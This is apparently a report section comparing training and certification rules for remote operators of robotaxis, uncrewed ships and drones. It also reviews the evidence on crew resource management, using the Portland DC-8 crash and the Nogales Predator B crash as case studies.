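Because there are so few outside requirements, Senator Markey's 2026 inquiry is the closest thing to a survey of what American companies do. Its most useful finding about training is how much the companies differ. For example, Aurora and Tesla draw on experienced drivers, while Waymo also employs agents who have no American licence. Differences between the jobs partly explain this, since only some remote operators ever have to drive. But companies with similar jobs also made different choices, and no regulator had told any of them what a sufficient course must include.

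The inquiry could not determine which programme works best. The answers given by letter were not audited, and there was no count of how often operators intervene incorrectly, so a careless programme can look much like a careful one.

Germany has unusually strict requirements. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or deactivate the car from a distance. Under a 2022 ordinance, that person needs a degree in engineering or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence for the class of vehicle, and training from the manufacturer. Remote driving comes under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. The degree requirement makes most sense for faults, when the supervisor has to work out what the car's systems are doing, but is less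 obviously useful for tasks such as recognising a school bus.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, provides for licensed operators for journeys on which nobody in the car is in charge. The government did not plan to bring the full system into force until the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can consult BSI Flex 1887, a voluntary guide to the human factors of remote driving that the British Standards Institution published in 2023.

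### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act doesn't specify how much training overseers need or how to test it.

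These articles mostly don't apply to remote operation centres, although they seem to describe them. Article 2 exempts AI in certain regulated products from nearly all of the Act. Section B of Annex I lists the laws that regulate these products, including those for motor vehicles, marine equipment and civil aviation. The aviation entry covers unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. EU lawmakers intended to apply AI requirements to these products through the listed laws. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws, it must take the AI Act's design requirements into account.

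Those design requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26. So if the Commission carried all of them over into vehicle law, manufacturers would have to build cars that a person can oversee, but nobody would have a new duty to train that person.

The Act's treatment of ships is less clear, because the marine equipment law covers particular items of equipment, not the whole ship. A navigation system outside that law would need some other basis to count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic and supplying water, gas and electricity, but not shipping. The road traffic entry fits a network of traffic signals better than it fits a robotaxi.

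The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion would not cover a drone that an army shares with a civilian rescue service, though the aviation exemption might still apply. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

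### Ships: detailed standards, little law

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July but is voluntary, and nearly every provision uses the word "should". The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes it as a framework for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, member states expect to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

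The code starts from the existing rules for seafarers, the 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW). A remote operator at any level should have qualifications no lower than STCW requires. Operators should also be trained in remote operations, evaluated on what they have learned, and familiarised with the particular ship and centre. Emergency drills should include the people ashore, and any crew still aboard should practise with the remote operators.

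Two of the code's provisions address problems that training can't solve. An operator who takes over a watch should get enough time and information to build situation awareness before becoming responsible for the ship, which is what the agent in Austin lacked. Employers should also design watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive, though the code doesn't say how. Making employers responsible for this is sensible, because people are poor at sustaining attention on a screen when little is happening. The code also doesn't settle pay or employment conditions. According to a British-led proposal to redraft the training chapter, which the Council of the EU circulated in 2025, IMO members had left labour and social questions about remote operators to the International Labour Organization.

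The code contains no syllabus, but several are available. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the longest. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) started with the work done on three kinds of ship: a small container feeder, a passenger and vehicle ferry, and a long-haul bulk carrier. They held interviews and workshops, observed ships in operation, and broke the work down into tasks. Then they assigned the tasks to roles ashore and worked out what each role would need to know.

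EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres (CMOROC)* (2023) proposes a basic programme for navigators, engineers and system administrators, and an advanced one for senior navigators and engineers. Each course lasts 15 weeks. Trainees then work in a centre for 15 weeks after the basic course and 8 after the advanced one, so the two programmes together take about a year. The basic programme includes a module on keeping a safe monitoring watch over a fleet, and the advanced programme covers taking direct control "under any condition". Jung and colleagues offered the curricula as a basis for discussion and accepted that too little was known about future centres to write final guidelines.

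DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and certifies ships, published a standard and a certification scheme in 2021. The standard, *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021), set out the skills operators need, and a revised edition replaced it in October 2022. The *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) is still current and covers training, time spent in a centre, assessment, certification and recertification. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, the required skills include handling emergencies, managing people and equipment within the centre, and communicating with outsiders on the ship's behalf.

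DNV wrote the documents with the Norwegian Maritime Authority, a university and two companies, Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen. Following the documents is voluntary. DNV also offers to certify training centres, simulators and courses, so it has a commercial interest in the documents' success. But the scheme includes an exam by someone other than the operator's employer, which most American robotaxi staff don't have to take.

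### One syllabus in detail

The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) launched a detailed scheme, the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), as a voluntary trial on 30 June 2025. A separate, binding rule requires operators of small uncrewed vessels certified under the UK's Workboat Code to hold the same certificates that the code specifies for crewed boats. MCA's *MGN 703* (2024), a guidance notice, explains how owners should meet that rule and which further training operators need before they stand a watch ashore.

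MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) covers uncrewed vessels less than 24 metres long and below 500 gross tonnage. It requires applicants to already hold a commercial certificate for workboats, an STCW officer's certificate, or a deck officer's certificate for fishing vessels. MCA's *RO Role Descriptor* assumes that applicants have the experience behind that certificate, so the course doesn't teach seamanship from scratch.

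MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) divides the training into three stages. The operational course takes at least 40 contact hours and leads to a first certificate, which allows the holder to stand watches. The operator then works at least 120 hours in a centre, spread over at least 15 days, and completes a record book under an experienced colleague. A management course of at least 40 hours leads to the second certificate. The minimum for both levels is 200 hours, and candidates have up to five years to finish. Company training and familiarisation with the vessel are additional.

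The topics in MGN 703 show what remote work adds to ordinary seafaring. Trainees learn how cameras and screens distort their sense of distance, how to plot a vessel's position when the signal is delayed, and which functions to keep when the connection weakens. They also plan abort points into a voyage and practise transferring control to another centre. Some topics require practical work, such as demonstrating a handover between operators. Others require only an explanation, including the limits of automated navigation and the operator's responsibility for intervening in it. That is an odd choice, because deciding when to intervene is the part of supervision that most needs practice.

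The training simulator must look like a working remote centre and run in real time. It must also reproduce connection failures, faults in the vessel and the centre, security incidents and emergencies. After a briefing, the trainee completes a recorded exercise. Peers review the exercise, and an instructor discusses it afterwards. Each candidate gets a workstation for individual tests.

The scheme's sample checklists include one for a fire in the operation centre, an emergency that pilots on board an aircraft have never had to plan for. The operator raises the alarm, informs the master, puts a back-up centre on standby and considers stopping the vessel. If everyone has to evacuate, the operator manoeuvres the vessel away from danger, puts it into its fallback state and begins transferring control. A similar checklist covers a colleague who collapses at the controls.

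The scheme's list of what the simulator must reproduce doesn't include an automated system that works normally but misreads the scene. A trainer could cover this under vessel faults but doesn't have to. The omission is partly because the MCA wrote the scheme for vessels that people control remotely. It would be a serious gap in training for supervisors of more autonomous ships, because seeing the automation fail is the best-tested remedy for trusting it too much.

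Written tests come from a question bank large enough for four different papers, and the training provider reviews the bank every year. For practical tests, instructors must have clear pass and fail criteria and a time limit. Candidates know the method and the criteria in advance, which is fair but makes it harder to find out what they would do when something goes wrong without warning. MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* set a standard for every competence, and some are modest. For example, a candidate defining key terms has to use the terminology correctly.

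The pilot scheme requires at least one instructor for every eight candidates. Instructors need a teaching qualification, a maritime certificate, 400 hours as a remote operator and the scheme's own remote operator certificate. Taken literally, the last requirement would leave nobody qualified to teach the first course.

**Refreshers.** To keep the certificate valid, an operator must work at least 400 hours over at least 50 days in five years and take a refresher course. The minimum averages ten eight-hour days a year, but an operator could complete it all in the first year, spend the next four away from the controls, and still qualify for the refresher. Waymo requires requalification far more often, every six months, although the two jobs are hard to compare.

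The British scheme requires at least 40 hours of training for a first certificate, while the CMOROC course takes 15 weeks. Vessel size explains part of the difference, since CMOROC covers bulk carriers and passenger ferries and the British scheme covers boats under 24 metres. CMOROC also aims to prepare people for fleets and for systems that don't exist yet. There are plans to revise the British scheme after its trial. Neither course length is based on a comparison of how well graduates of shorter and longer courses perform.

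SeaBot Maritime, a British company, first gained voluntary MCA recognition for its remote operator course in 2022, before the scheme existed. Ocean News' *SeaBot Maritime Advances Safe and Compliant Remote Operations* reports that the agency has since assessed the version taught in Plymouth against MGN 703. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 7* (2023) also recommends supervised experience with a record book.

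### The requirements side by side

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule or programme | Status | Who needs training | In what | How they prove competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO remote pilot licence | Binding through national law | Pilots of drones on international instrument flights | Aviation knowledge and remote flying | State licence |
| US Part 107 | Binding | Commercial pilots of small drones | Airspace, weather, rules | FAA knowledge test, refresher every two years |
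| US Part 108 | Proposed | Operations supervisors, flight coordinators | Knowledge specific to each role | Company's responsibility; no FAA certificate |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the armed forces | Operators and commanders of weapons with autonomous functions | What the autonomy can and cannot do | Left to each service |
| California's 2018 driverless testing rule | State regulation; rewrite proposed in 2025 | Remote operators of test cars | Their own duties | Company certifies them; driving licence |
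| German ordinance of 2022 | Binding | Technical supervisors | Engineering and the specific vehicle | Degree or technician's qualification, driving licence, manufacturer's training |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, but largely excludes vehicles, aircraft and military systems | Overseers of high-risk AI | Whatever is necessary | Left to the employer |
| IMO MASS Code | Voluntary | Remote ship operators | Seafaring, remote operations, the particular ship | STCW-level qualification and an evaluation |
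| MCA pilot scheme | Voluntary | Remote operators of small uncrewed vessels | Remote navigation, connections, emergencies | Maritime certificate, tests, record book |
| DNV scheme | Voluntary | Staff of remote control centres for ships | Emergencies, communication, use of the system | Examination and certificate |
| Waymo's programme | Company practice | Remote agents | Each type of request | Internal test, repeated every six months |

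The requirements in the table also differ on what background an operator should have. Germany calls for a technically qualified person to supervise a driverless car, most of the maritime schemes call for a seafarer, and the proposed American drone rules would let companies hire someone without a pilot's certificate. Regulators have had to guess which existing profession the new job most resembles, and in shipping the question is openly disputed.

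### Do ship operators need to have been to sea?

An STCW certificate requires time at sea as well as knowledge. A deck officer normally needs at least 12 months at sea within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. A rule that remote operators must hold the certificate therefore implicitly requires sea time.

Jung and colleagues compared the tasks in a future centre with the STCW tables and concluded that the existing qualifications were fully necessary, with very few exceptions. Their programme requires navigators and engineers to hold a certificate. According to EMSA's summary, system administrators may instead enter with equivalent training of another kind.

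There are good reasons to want experienced sailors as remote navigators. A remote navigator reads motion from a display, and someone who has stood on a bridge in a heavy sea has a better idea of what the numbers mean and what the sensors might be missing. The collision rules also require navigators to take the precautions of ordinary seamanship, much of which is habit. Most nearby ships will have people on board for years to come, and a remote operator has to anticipate what those people will do.

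But for CMOROC, Jung and colleagues derived much of the remote operator's future job from work on today's ships, so it was bound to resemble what officers do now. Their comparison strongly suggests that remote operators need most of what a ship's officer knows, but it doesn't establish whether they have to learn it on board. A simulator can teach collision rules and give a trainee more near misses in a week than an officer might meet in a year. Sea service also includes plenty of work with no counterpart ashore, and it gives no practice in monitoring several ships through software.

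DNV's scheme is more flexible. It lets relevant experience from other industries replace time in a remote centre, subject to a documented, case-by-case evaluation. A former air traffic controller, for example, might cite skill in monitoring many moving objects at once. Such experience can replace only practice ashore, not a seagoing certificate.

The MASS Code doesn't quite settle whether remote operators need STCW qualifications either. Its section on remote operators sets them as a minimum, but an earlier paragraph says that a flag state, the country where the ship is registered, "may" consider STCW standards for roles in the centre. *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, emphasises the "may" wording and adds that the decision holds only for the present. The STCW convention covers people serving on board ships, so without national rules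 it doesn't bind remote operators. Countries that want remote operators from other backgrounds have some room to argue, at least until the mandatory code arrives.

For now, requiring a certificate is the more cautious choice, especially for large ships. Experienced officers are available, and relaxing the rule later would be easier than rescuing a ship after its operator misjudged the weather. Researchers could test the rule by giving certified officers and well-trained newcomers the same emergencies in the same simulator. The case for the rule would be much stronger if the officers did better, but if the newcomers did as well, a year at sea would be hard to defend as an entry requirement.

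If uncrewed ships become common, fewer people will also gain experience on board, a problem Bainbridge foresaw for automated plants. Certificate renewal rules may speed up this decline. The MCA already accepts watchkeeping in a remote centre as grounds for renewing a seagoing certificate, and the MASS Code allows other countries to do the same. An officer could come ashore at 25, renew the certificate every five years, and still count as a qualified mariner at 60 without having gone back to sea.

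## What is crew resource management, and how well does it work?

Crew resource management (CRM) trains people to work with the others on the job, whereas licences and certificates mostly test what one person knows and can do. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by working airline captains, still defines it much as its founders did, as "using all available resources, information, equipment, and people" to fly safely and efficiently. Airlines began teaching it after several crashes in which the crew already had the information they needed to prevent the accident.

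### The crash at Portland

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. As the landing gear came down, the crew heard a thump and felt the aircraft swing to the right, and not all the lights confirming that the wheels had locked came on. A corroded part had failed, letting the right-hand gear fall freely. The captain chose to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an emergency landing.

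The aircraft had about an hour's fuel left at that point. The FAA's online account of the accident, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, puts the fuel at about 13,300 pounds and the burn rate at about 220 pounds a minute. The cockpit instruments showed both figures, but none of the three crew members used them to work out when the aircraft had to land.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reconstructs the conversation from the cockpit recording. At about 5:49 p.m. the first officer asked the captain how much fuel the gauges showed, and the captain said "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds, which would last less than 23 minutes. Soon afterwards, the captain asked the flight engineer for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air, and the engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel". The captain kept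 to his plan. About a quarter of an hour later, the first officer told him they were losing an engine. The captain asked why, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." All four engines had stopped by the time the aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

The NTSB concluded that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to his colleagues' remarks about it. It also criticised those colleagues, who had either not fully grasped how critical the fuel was or not got their concern across. The first failure calls for training in working out how long the fuel will last, and the second for training in stating a danger plainly instead of hinting at it. Both probably happened at Portland, since the flight engineer warned that fuel would run low but, according to the FAA, also seemed surprised when it ran out.

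Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006) recounts that NASA researchers linked more than 60 American jet accidents between 1968 and 1976 to failures that included poor decision-making and leadership. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew was so preoccupied with a landing gear light that they let their aircraft descend into the Everglades. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United became the first airline to adopt crew resource management (CRM) in 1981. The law now requires CRM training for both pilots and cabin crew.

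### What crews learn

CRM courses teach non-technical skills, the social and mental skills that complement technical ones. These usually include communication, assertiveness, leadership, workload management, shared awareness and decision-making.

At Portland, better communication might have meant the engineer stating how many minutes of fuel remained, the captain repeating the figure and the engineer confirming it. Trainers call this closed-loop communication, and it makes an important message harder to miss. Assertiveness is harder to teach, because a junior officer may worry about offending the captain. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* (Marshall and Flanagan, 2010) describes role play in which trainees practise raising a concern and suggesting an action without undermining the leader.

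Leaders have to learn to invite questions and take them seriously. They also learn to divide the work, so that one pilot keeps flying and watching the fuel while somebody else deals with the landing gear. Crew members share awareness when they understand the situation in the same way, including how much time they have left. A good decision at Portland would have included a time to stop investigating and land.

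CRM courses differ in which of these skills they teach. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) examined 20 courses in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. Nineteen taught cooperation and nineteen taught leadership, but only twelve covered decision-making and ten covered situation awareness. Because two courses called CRM can have little in common, it is hard to say whether CRM works in general.

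### Classroom, simulator, debriefing

Training usually begins in a classroom, with short lectures and discussions of real accidents. The crew then flies a complete trip in a simulator, with each person in their normal role. Problems arise, and the instructor doesn't pause the exercise to help. Airlines call this simulator session line-oriented flight training.

Afterwards the crew watches parts of the recording with a facilitator, who tries to get them to explain their choices. The facilitator might ask why nobody mentioned the fuel for ten minutes, and what each person thought the others knew. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) reviewed how high-risk industries learn from incidents, and found that methods such as debriefing and simulation helped people learn when the sessions took place soon after the event and had an efficient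 facilitator.

Assessors judge non-technical skills with behavioural markers, which are observable actions such as stating a plan aloud or questioning a doubtful instruction. A well-known European list, NOTECHS, groups the skills under cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision-making. Its designers left out stress and fatigue because these are too hard to observe. Situation awareness is also partly hidden, so an assessor has to infer it from what a pilot says and checks. *Maritime Resource Management*, a 2020 review of ship training by Praetorius, Hult and Österman, adds that reliable ratings require repeated observations and well-prepared assessors.

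A very realistic simulator isn't essential. Pollitt and colleagues argue that simpler simulations can teach coordination just as well, or better, if trainers design them carefully. Praetorius and colleagues warn that realistic equipment can lead trainees to focus on operating it rather than on working with each other.

Courses often fall short of this model. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, e-learning has replaced classroom CRM at many airlines over the past few years. A pilot who clicks through slides alone learns what happened at Portland but gets no practice in disagreeing with a captain. Pollitt and colleagues describe a wider drift towards box-ticking. Regulators add topics after major accidents but give little guidance on what to teach about them, and at many airlines pilots write the courses without help from specialists in psychology or training. The American armed forces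 still organise their CRM around seven skills chosen in the 1990s.

### Threat and error management

Early CRM concentrated on individual attitudes, especially those of domineering captains. In the 1980s and early 1990s it expanded to cover teamwork, automation, and the work of cabin crew, dispatchers and maintenance staff. By the late 1990s its developers had accepted that even good crews make mistakes, so they taught crews to avoid errors, catch those that happen, and limit the harm from any they miss. In the early 2000s they extended this approach to threats, creating threat and error management (TEM), which has been CRM's main framework since.

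A threat is a complication that the crew didn't cause, such as a storm, a faulty part or a late change of runway. An error is something the crew does wrong or fails to do. Either can lead to an undesired state, in which the aircraft's position, speed or condition leaves too little margin for safety. Crews try to anticipate threats in their briefings and catch errors while they are still harmless. If the aircraft enters an undesired state, they correct it before discussing what caused it.

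At Portland, the faulty landing gear was the threat, losing track of the fuel was the error, and circling with too little fuel left for any delay was the undesired state. A crew trained in TEM would ideally have treated the gear problem as a reason to watch everything else more closely, and agreed at the start when to land. The FAA similarly concludes that preoccupation with an emergency can be riskier than the emergency itself.

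Pollitt and colleagues report a serious criticism of TEM, that it assumes people can identify and largely predict threats. A crew can plan for a thunderstorm on the radar but not for a failure nobody has imagined. In 2015 European regulators added resilience and the management of startle and surprise to the CRM syllabus. These topics are better suited to unforeseen failures, but resilience is abstract, and trainers have found it hard to turn into exercises.

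### The evidence, level by level

Researchers usually judge training on Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently as a result, and whether the organisation does better. For CRM, there is less evidence at each successive level.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the trainers wanted. A follow-up review also led by Salas, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the findings on learning and behaviour were mixed, both within and between industries. Neither review could establish whether CRM had improved safety.

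O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, reached a more favourable result by combining the figures from separate studies. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but only 16 studies met their criteria.

Havinga and colleagues reviewed only studies from industries outside the cockpit and applied stricter criteria. Each study had to compare trainees before and after the course or with a control group, report basic statistics and use a sound measure. Only six results, from three studies, met these criteria. Two were positive, one was mixed and three showed no effect.

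| Trainees | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant operators, 1992 | All the attitudes tested | – |
| Nuclear plant operators, 2011 | Team behaviour in a simulator | Self-reported situation awareness and workload |
| Offshore oil crews, 2003 | Attitudes to decision-making and personal limits | Attitudes to situation awareness and communication; knowledge |

Six results are too few to show that CRM fails. The oil crews took their last knowledge test just before going home, so they may not have tried hard, and their attitude scores were high to begin with. But the positive results are uncertain too. In the 2011 study, the trained operators had more experience than the control group, and the people who rated their behaviour had designed and taught the course. All three studies took their measurements right after training, so we can't tell whether any improvement lasted.

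Changes in attitude are a poor measure of changes in behaviour. In the studies that Havinga and colleagues reviewed, the largest change in any attitude was 9%, or less than half a point on a five-point scale, and they found only weak evidence that such changes affect what people do. A pilot can finish a course convinced that first officers should speak up and still say nothing on the next flight. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which many first officers hesitated to speak when the atmosphere on the flight deck made speaking up feel risky. They also note that there are few recent evaluations, although CRM researchers have been asking for better ones for twenty years.

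### Why accident rates can't settle it

Airline accidents have become much rarer since 1978, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to CRM. Over the same period, airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better navigation and better warnings of nearby terrain. Because CRM is compulsory, researchers can't compare airline crews trained in it with similar crews who weren't. Serious accidents are also so rare that a single airline could train everyone and wait decades without learning whether its risk had halved. Counting only the accidents caused by poor teamwork doesn't solve the problem, because deciding what caused an accident is partly a matter of judgement.

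One shipping company reported large improvements on several measures between 1992, when it started CRM training, and 1996. Havinga and colleagues point out that the company was introducing three other safety measures at the time, that accidents were falling across the industry, and that there was no control group. CRM may well have helped, but the company's figures can't show how much. Similarly, in aviation, CRM probably improves how crews work together, at least for a while, but nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented.

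### On a ship's bridge

The shipping industry adopted CRM early. A course for bridge crews appeared in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the IMO added bridge resource management to the STCW rules on seafarers' training. Versions followed for the engine room and for the whole ship, the last called maritime resource management. Ships' officers must now prove they know the principles, including how to allocate people and equipment, communicate, lead and be assertive.

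Little research has tested whether maritime crew resource management training works. Praetorius and colleagues found only 11 articles on maritime courses published between 2000 and 2018, and only five of those evaluated the training. The courses lasted from four hours to several days. Several studies found that trainees' attitudes or knowledge improved. Just one used behavioural markers to assess trainees during a real navigation exercise, and the trainees did no better than a control group at decision-making, situation awareness or leadership.

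Maritime trainers often used ready-made aviation packages without first working out what ships' officers needed to learn, which may be part of the explanation. Everyone who controls an airliner's flight is in the cockpit, but a ship's bridge depends on an engine room several decks below, so a course for the bridge alone leaves out many important conversations. Praetorius and colleagues recommend that departments train together and that, where possible, trainees take courses with the people they normally work with.

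Rank also works differently at sea. Some maritime researchers argue that ships need a firm hierarchy for routine work but a flatter one in emergencies. Four of the eleven maritime courses in the review by Havinga and colleagues had separate modules on managing emergencies. About a third of the average maritime course dealt with leadership and management, roughly twice the share in nuclear power or oil and gas courses.

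Crews who already know each other may gain less from the training. In one experiment, teams who had taken a bridge course showed no better shared understanding than untrained teams. They had worked together before, so their shared understanding may already have been good. But with only two teams in each group, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

### In hospitals and nuclear control rooms

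In emergency medicine, a trauma team may form when a patient is already in danger, with members who have never met and who settle their roles as they go. Marshall and Flanagan therefore recommend training individuals to work in any team rather than in a fixed group. Doctors and nurses also learn their professions separately, and unlike pilots, they don't all study the limits of human performance early on. In medicine, CRM usually stands for crisis resource management, since a hospital team often has no permanent crew.

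O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, concluded that the training can improve teamwork in healthcare, but they called for stronger and longer studies. The benefits may fade. Praetorius and colleagues describe a study in which operating-room staff rated safety and teamwork more highly just after a course, but the improvement shrank over time. Three intensive care units described in *Implementation of crew resource management* (2017) tried to keep their programmes going by acknowledging that their staff communicated poorly, setting aside regular time for CRM, and starting with a clear plan. Evidence from three units can't prove that these steps are necessary, but the steps are sensible precautions against staff forgetting what they learned in a one-day course.

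Nuclear control rooms are more like cockpits, because trained operators share a room, a set of displays and detailed procedures. The only two clearly positive results that Havinga and colleagues accepted also came from nuclear control rooms. People in the industry still disagree about what the training is for. Of eight papers on nuclear CRM, two linked it to following procedures more closely, while three described it as going beyond procedures. A course meant to improve compliance might teach operators to challenge a colleague who skips a step, which would be of limited use in a fault that no procedure covers.

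### What CRM takes for granted

These attempts to move CRM elsewhere show how much it depends on conditions in the cockpit. An airline crew is small and stays together for the whole flight. Even if the two pilots first met at the briefing, each knows from then on what the other is responsible for. A trauma team does not have this stability.

Everyone in a cockpit is also working on the same aircraft. When the first officer at Portland asked about fuel, a short question was enough because the others already knew which aircraft he meant and what it had been doing for the past half hour. Colleagues in a robotaxi centre usually would not have that background.

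Sharing a space also helps, because pilots can look at the same gauges, see a colleague reach for the wrong lever and hear hesitation in a voice. CRM encourages crew members to monitor each other and step in when someone is struggling, and both are much easier when they sit close together. A ship's engineer and navigator lose most of these cues even though they are on the same vessel.

Pilots at an airline can work together even when they barely know each other because they learn the same procedures and set phrases. Each can predict what the other should do next and notice when it doesn't happen. Cultural differences can complicate this. Pollitt and colleagues note that CRM developed largely from a Western perspective, and a phrase that sounds suitably direct to one captain may sound disrespectful to another.

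Above all, CRM assumes that colleagues can answer questions. The captain at Portland could have asked the flight engineer what "low on fuel" meant in minutes, and the engineer could have told him. An autopilot can display its settings, but it usually doesn't detect when the pilot has misunderstood them. As cockpit automation does more of the work, Pollitt and colleagues expect CRM training to spend more time teaching pilots to check and challenge automated information.

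Pilots who fly alone have a version of CRM called single-pilot resource management (SRM). In *Evaluating Crew Resource Management (CRM) and Single-Pilot Resource Management (SRM) in Aviation* (2024), Idowu, Augustine and colleagues judged SRM less effective than CRM at reducing errors and improving safety. This may be partly because solo pilots have no crewmates. Solo pilots in private and recreational flying also receive less consistent training in human factors, which Idowu and colleagues think might have contributed to the difference.

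## Which parts of crew resource management suit a remote crew?

A remote crew can use most of what crew resource management (CRM) teaches about working with other people, though much of it needs adapting for colleagues who are out of sight or about to go off shift. It is less clear whether any of it applies to the software that flies or steers the vehicle. Apart from some trials with simulated drone crews, which the next section covers, the evidence is mostly accident reports, comparisons between jobs, and argument.

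### The crash at Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a control station at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. A Border Patrol agent operated the camera from a second, almost identical console. Two more General Atomics employees, an avionics technician and a sensor operator, were in the station.

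The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes two consoles, each with a lever that could control either the engine's fuel supply or the camera's iris. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever usually stayed in the middle. Anyone transferring control of the aircraft to the camera console therefore had to push its lever forward first, or the engine would stop.

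The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes how a pilot's console froze at about half past three and he decided to switch to the other one. The Border Patrol agent gave up the second seat and left the station. The checklist called for a pilot at each console and for matching lever positions, and the agency expected the technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist. The technician twice told the pilot to switch consoles, but nobody went through the checklist. The pilot, who later said he was in a "hurry", switched without matching the levers, and the engine lost its fuel.

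An engine warning appeared four seconds later on a crowded display. The alarm made the same sound for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a satellite link had failed. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. He and the technician believed the second console had frozen too, so they cut the data link to make the drone climb and fly a pre-set route by itself, but it couldn't climb without an engine. The pilot's instructor then arrived from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the console and noticed that the controls were in the wrong position. By then the drone had dropped too low for the station to reach it. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

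Better teamwork might have saved the aircraft. Someone reading the checklist aloud would have reached the item on the lever before the transfer. A colleague who knew the aircraft found the mistake by looking, and the NTSB thought a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew cut the fuel to a similar drone while switching positions and restarted the engine.

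However, a CRM course would not have fixed much of what went wrong. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and had not done the training modules on handing over control. Most of his drone experience was on the Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match. The agency had agreed to let him fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in another building. According to the NTSB, the station's log listed 16 freezes in about four and a half months, with no data to explain them. CRM teaches people to use the resources they have, but the employer and the contractor had failed to supply some that this crew needed.

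The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations. They include making pilots proficient in emergency procedures and having ready access to a backup pilot or someone equally able to keep the flight safe. Most of the others concern equipment, maintenance and coordination with air traffic control, and none explicitly recommends CRM training.

### Neff's case for transfer

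Peter Neff, who has flown both drones of this type and ordinary aircraft, recalls that even pilots with thousands of hours quickly became overloaded when they first flew one of these drones. They had a camera view, delayed controls and no feel for the aircraft's movement, so they relied heavily on the camera operator. In *Crew Resource Management for Large Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations*, Neff (2019) argues that such crews need CRM, citing four accidents, including Nogales. All four involved the MQ-9, also known as the Predator B.

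In December 2011, an MQ-9 in the Seychelles developed engine trouble just after take-off, and the pilot returned too fast and ran off the end of the runway. Four months later, another pilot there accidentally shut down the engine after take-off and landed with the wheels up. The aircraft ended up in the ocean 4 minutes and 15 seconds after leaving the ground. U.S. Air Force investigators found that this pilot had cut the fuel with the condition lever, the same control that had caused the trouble at Nogales. In December 2012, a crew in Nevada relied on another crew's pre-flight inspection, which had left some controls wrongly set. The propeller went into reverse pitch whenever the throttle moved away from full thrust, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

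Neff sorted the errors in the four accidents using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers factors from company culture to a pilot's slips. Neff scored each type of error from 1 to 5 for frequency and again for severity, then multiplied the two scores. The 17 human factors totaled 421 points, and the top eight made up 77% of that total. Skill-based errors, which Neff treats as mistakes in handling the aircraft, ranked first with 77 points, or 18%. Communication and coordination ranked fourth with 8.6%.

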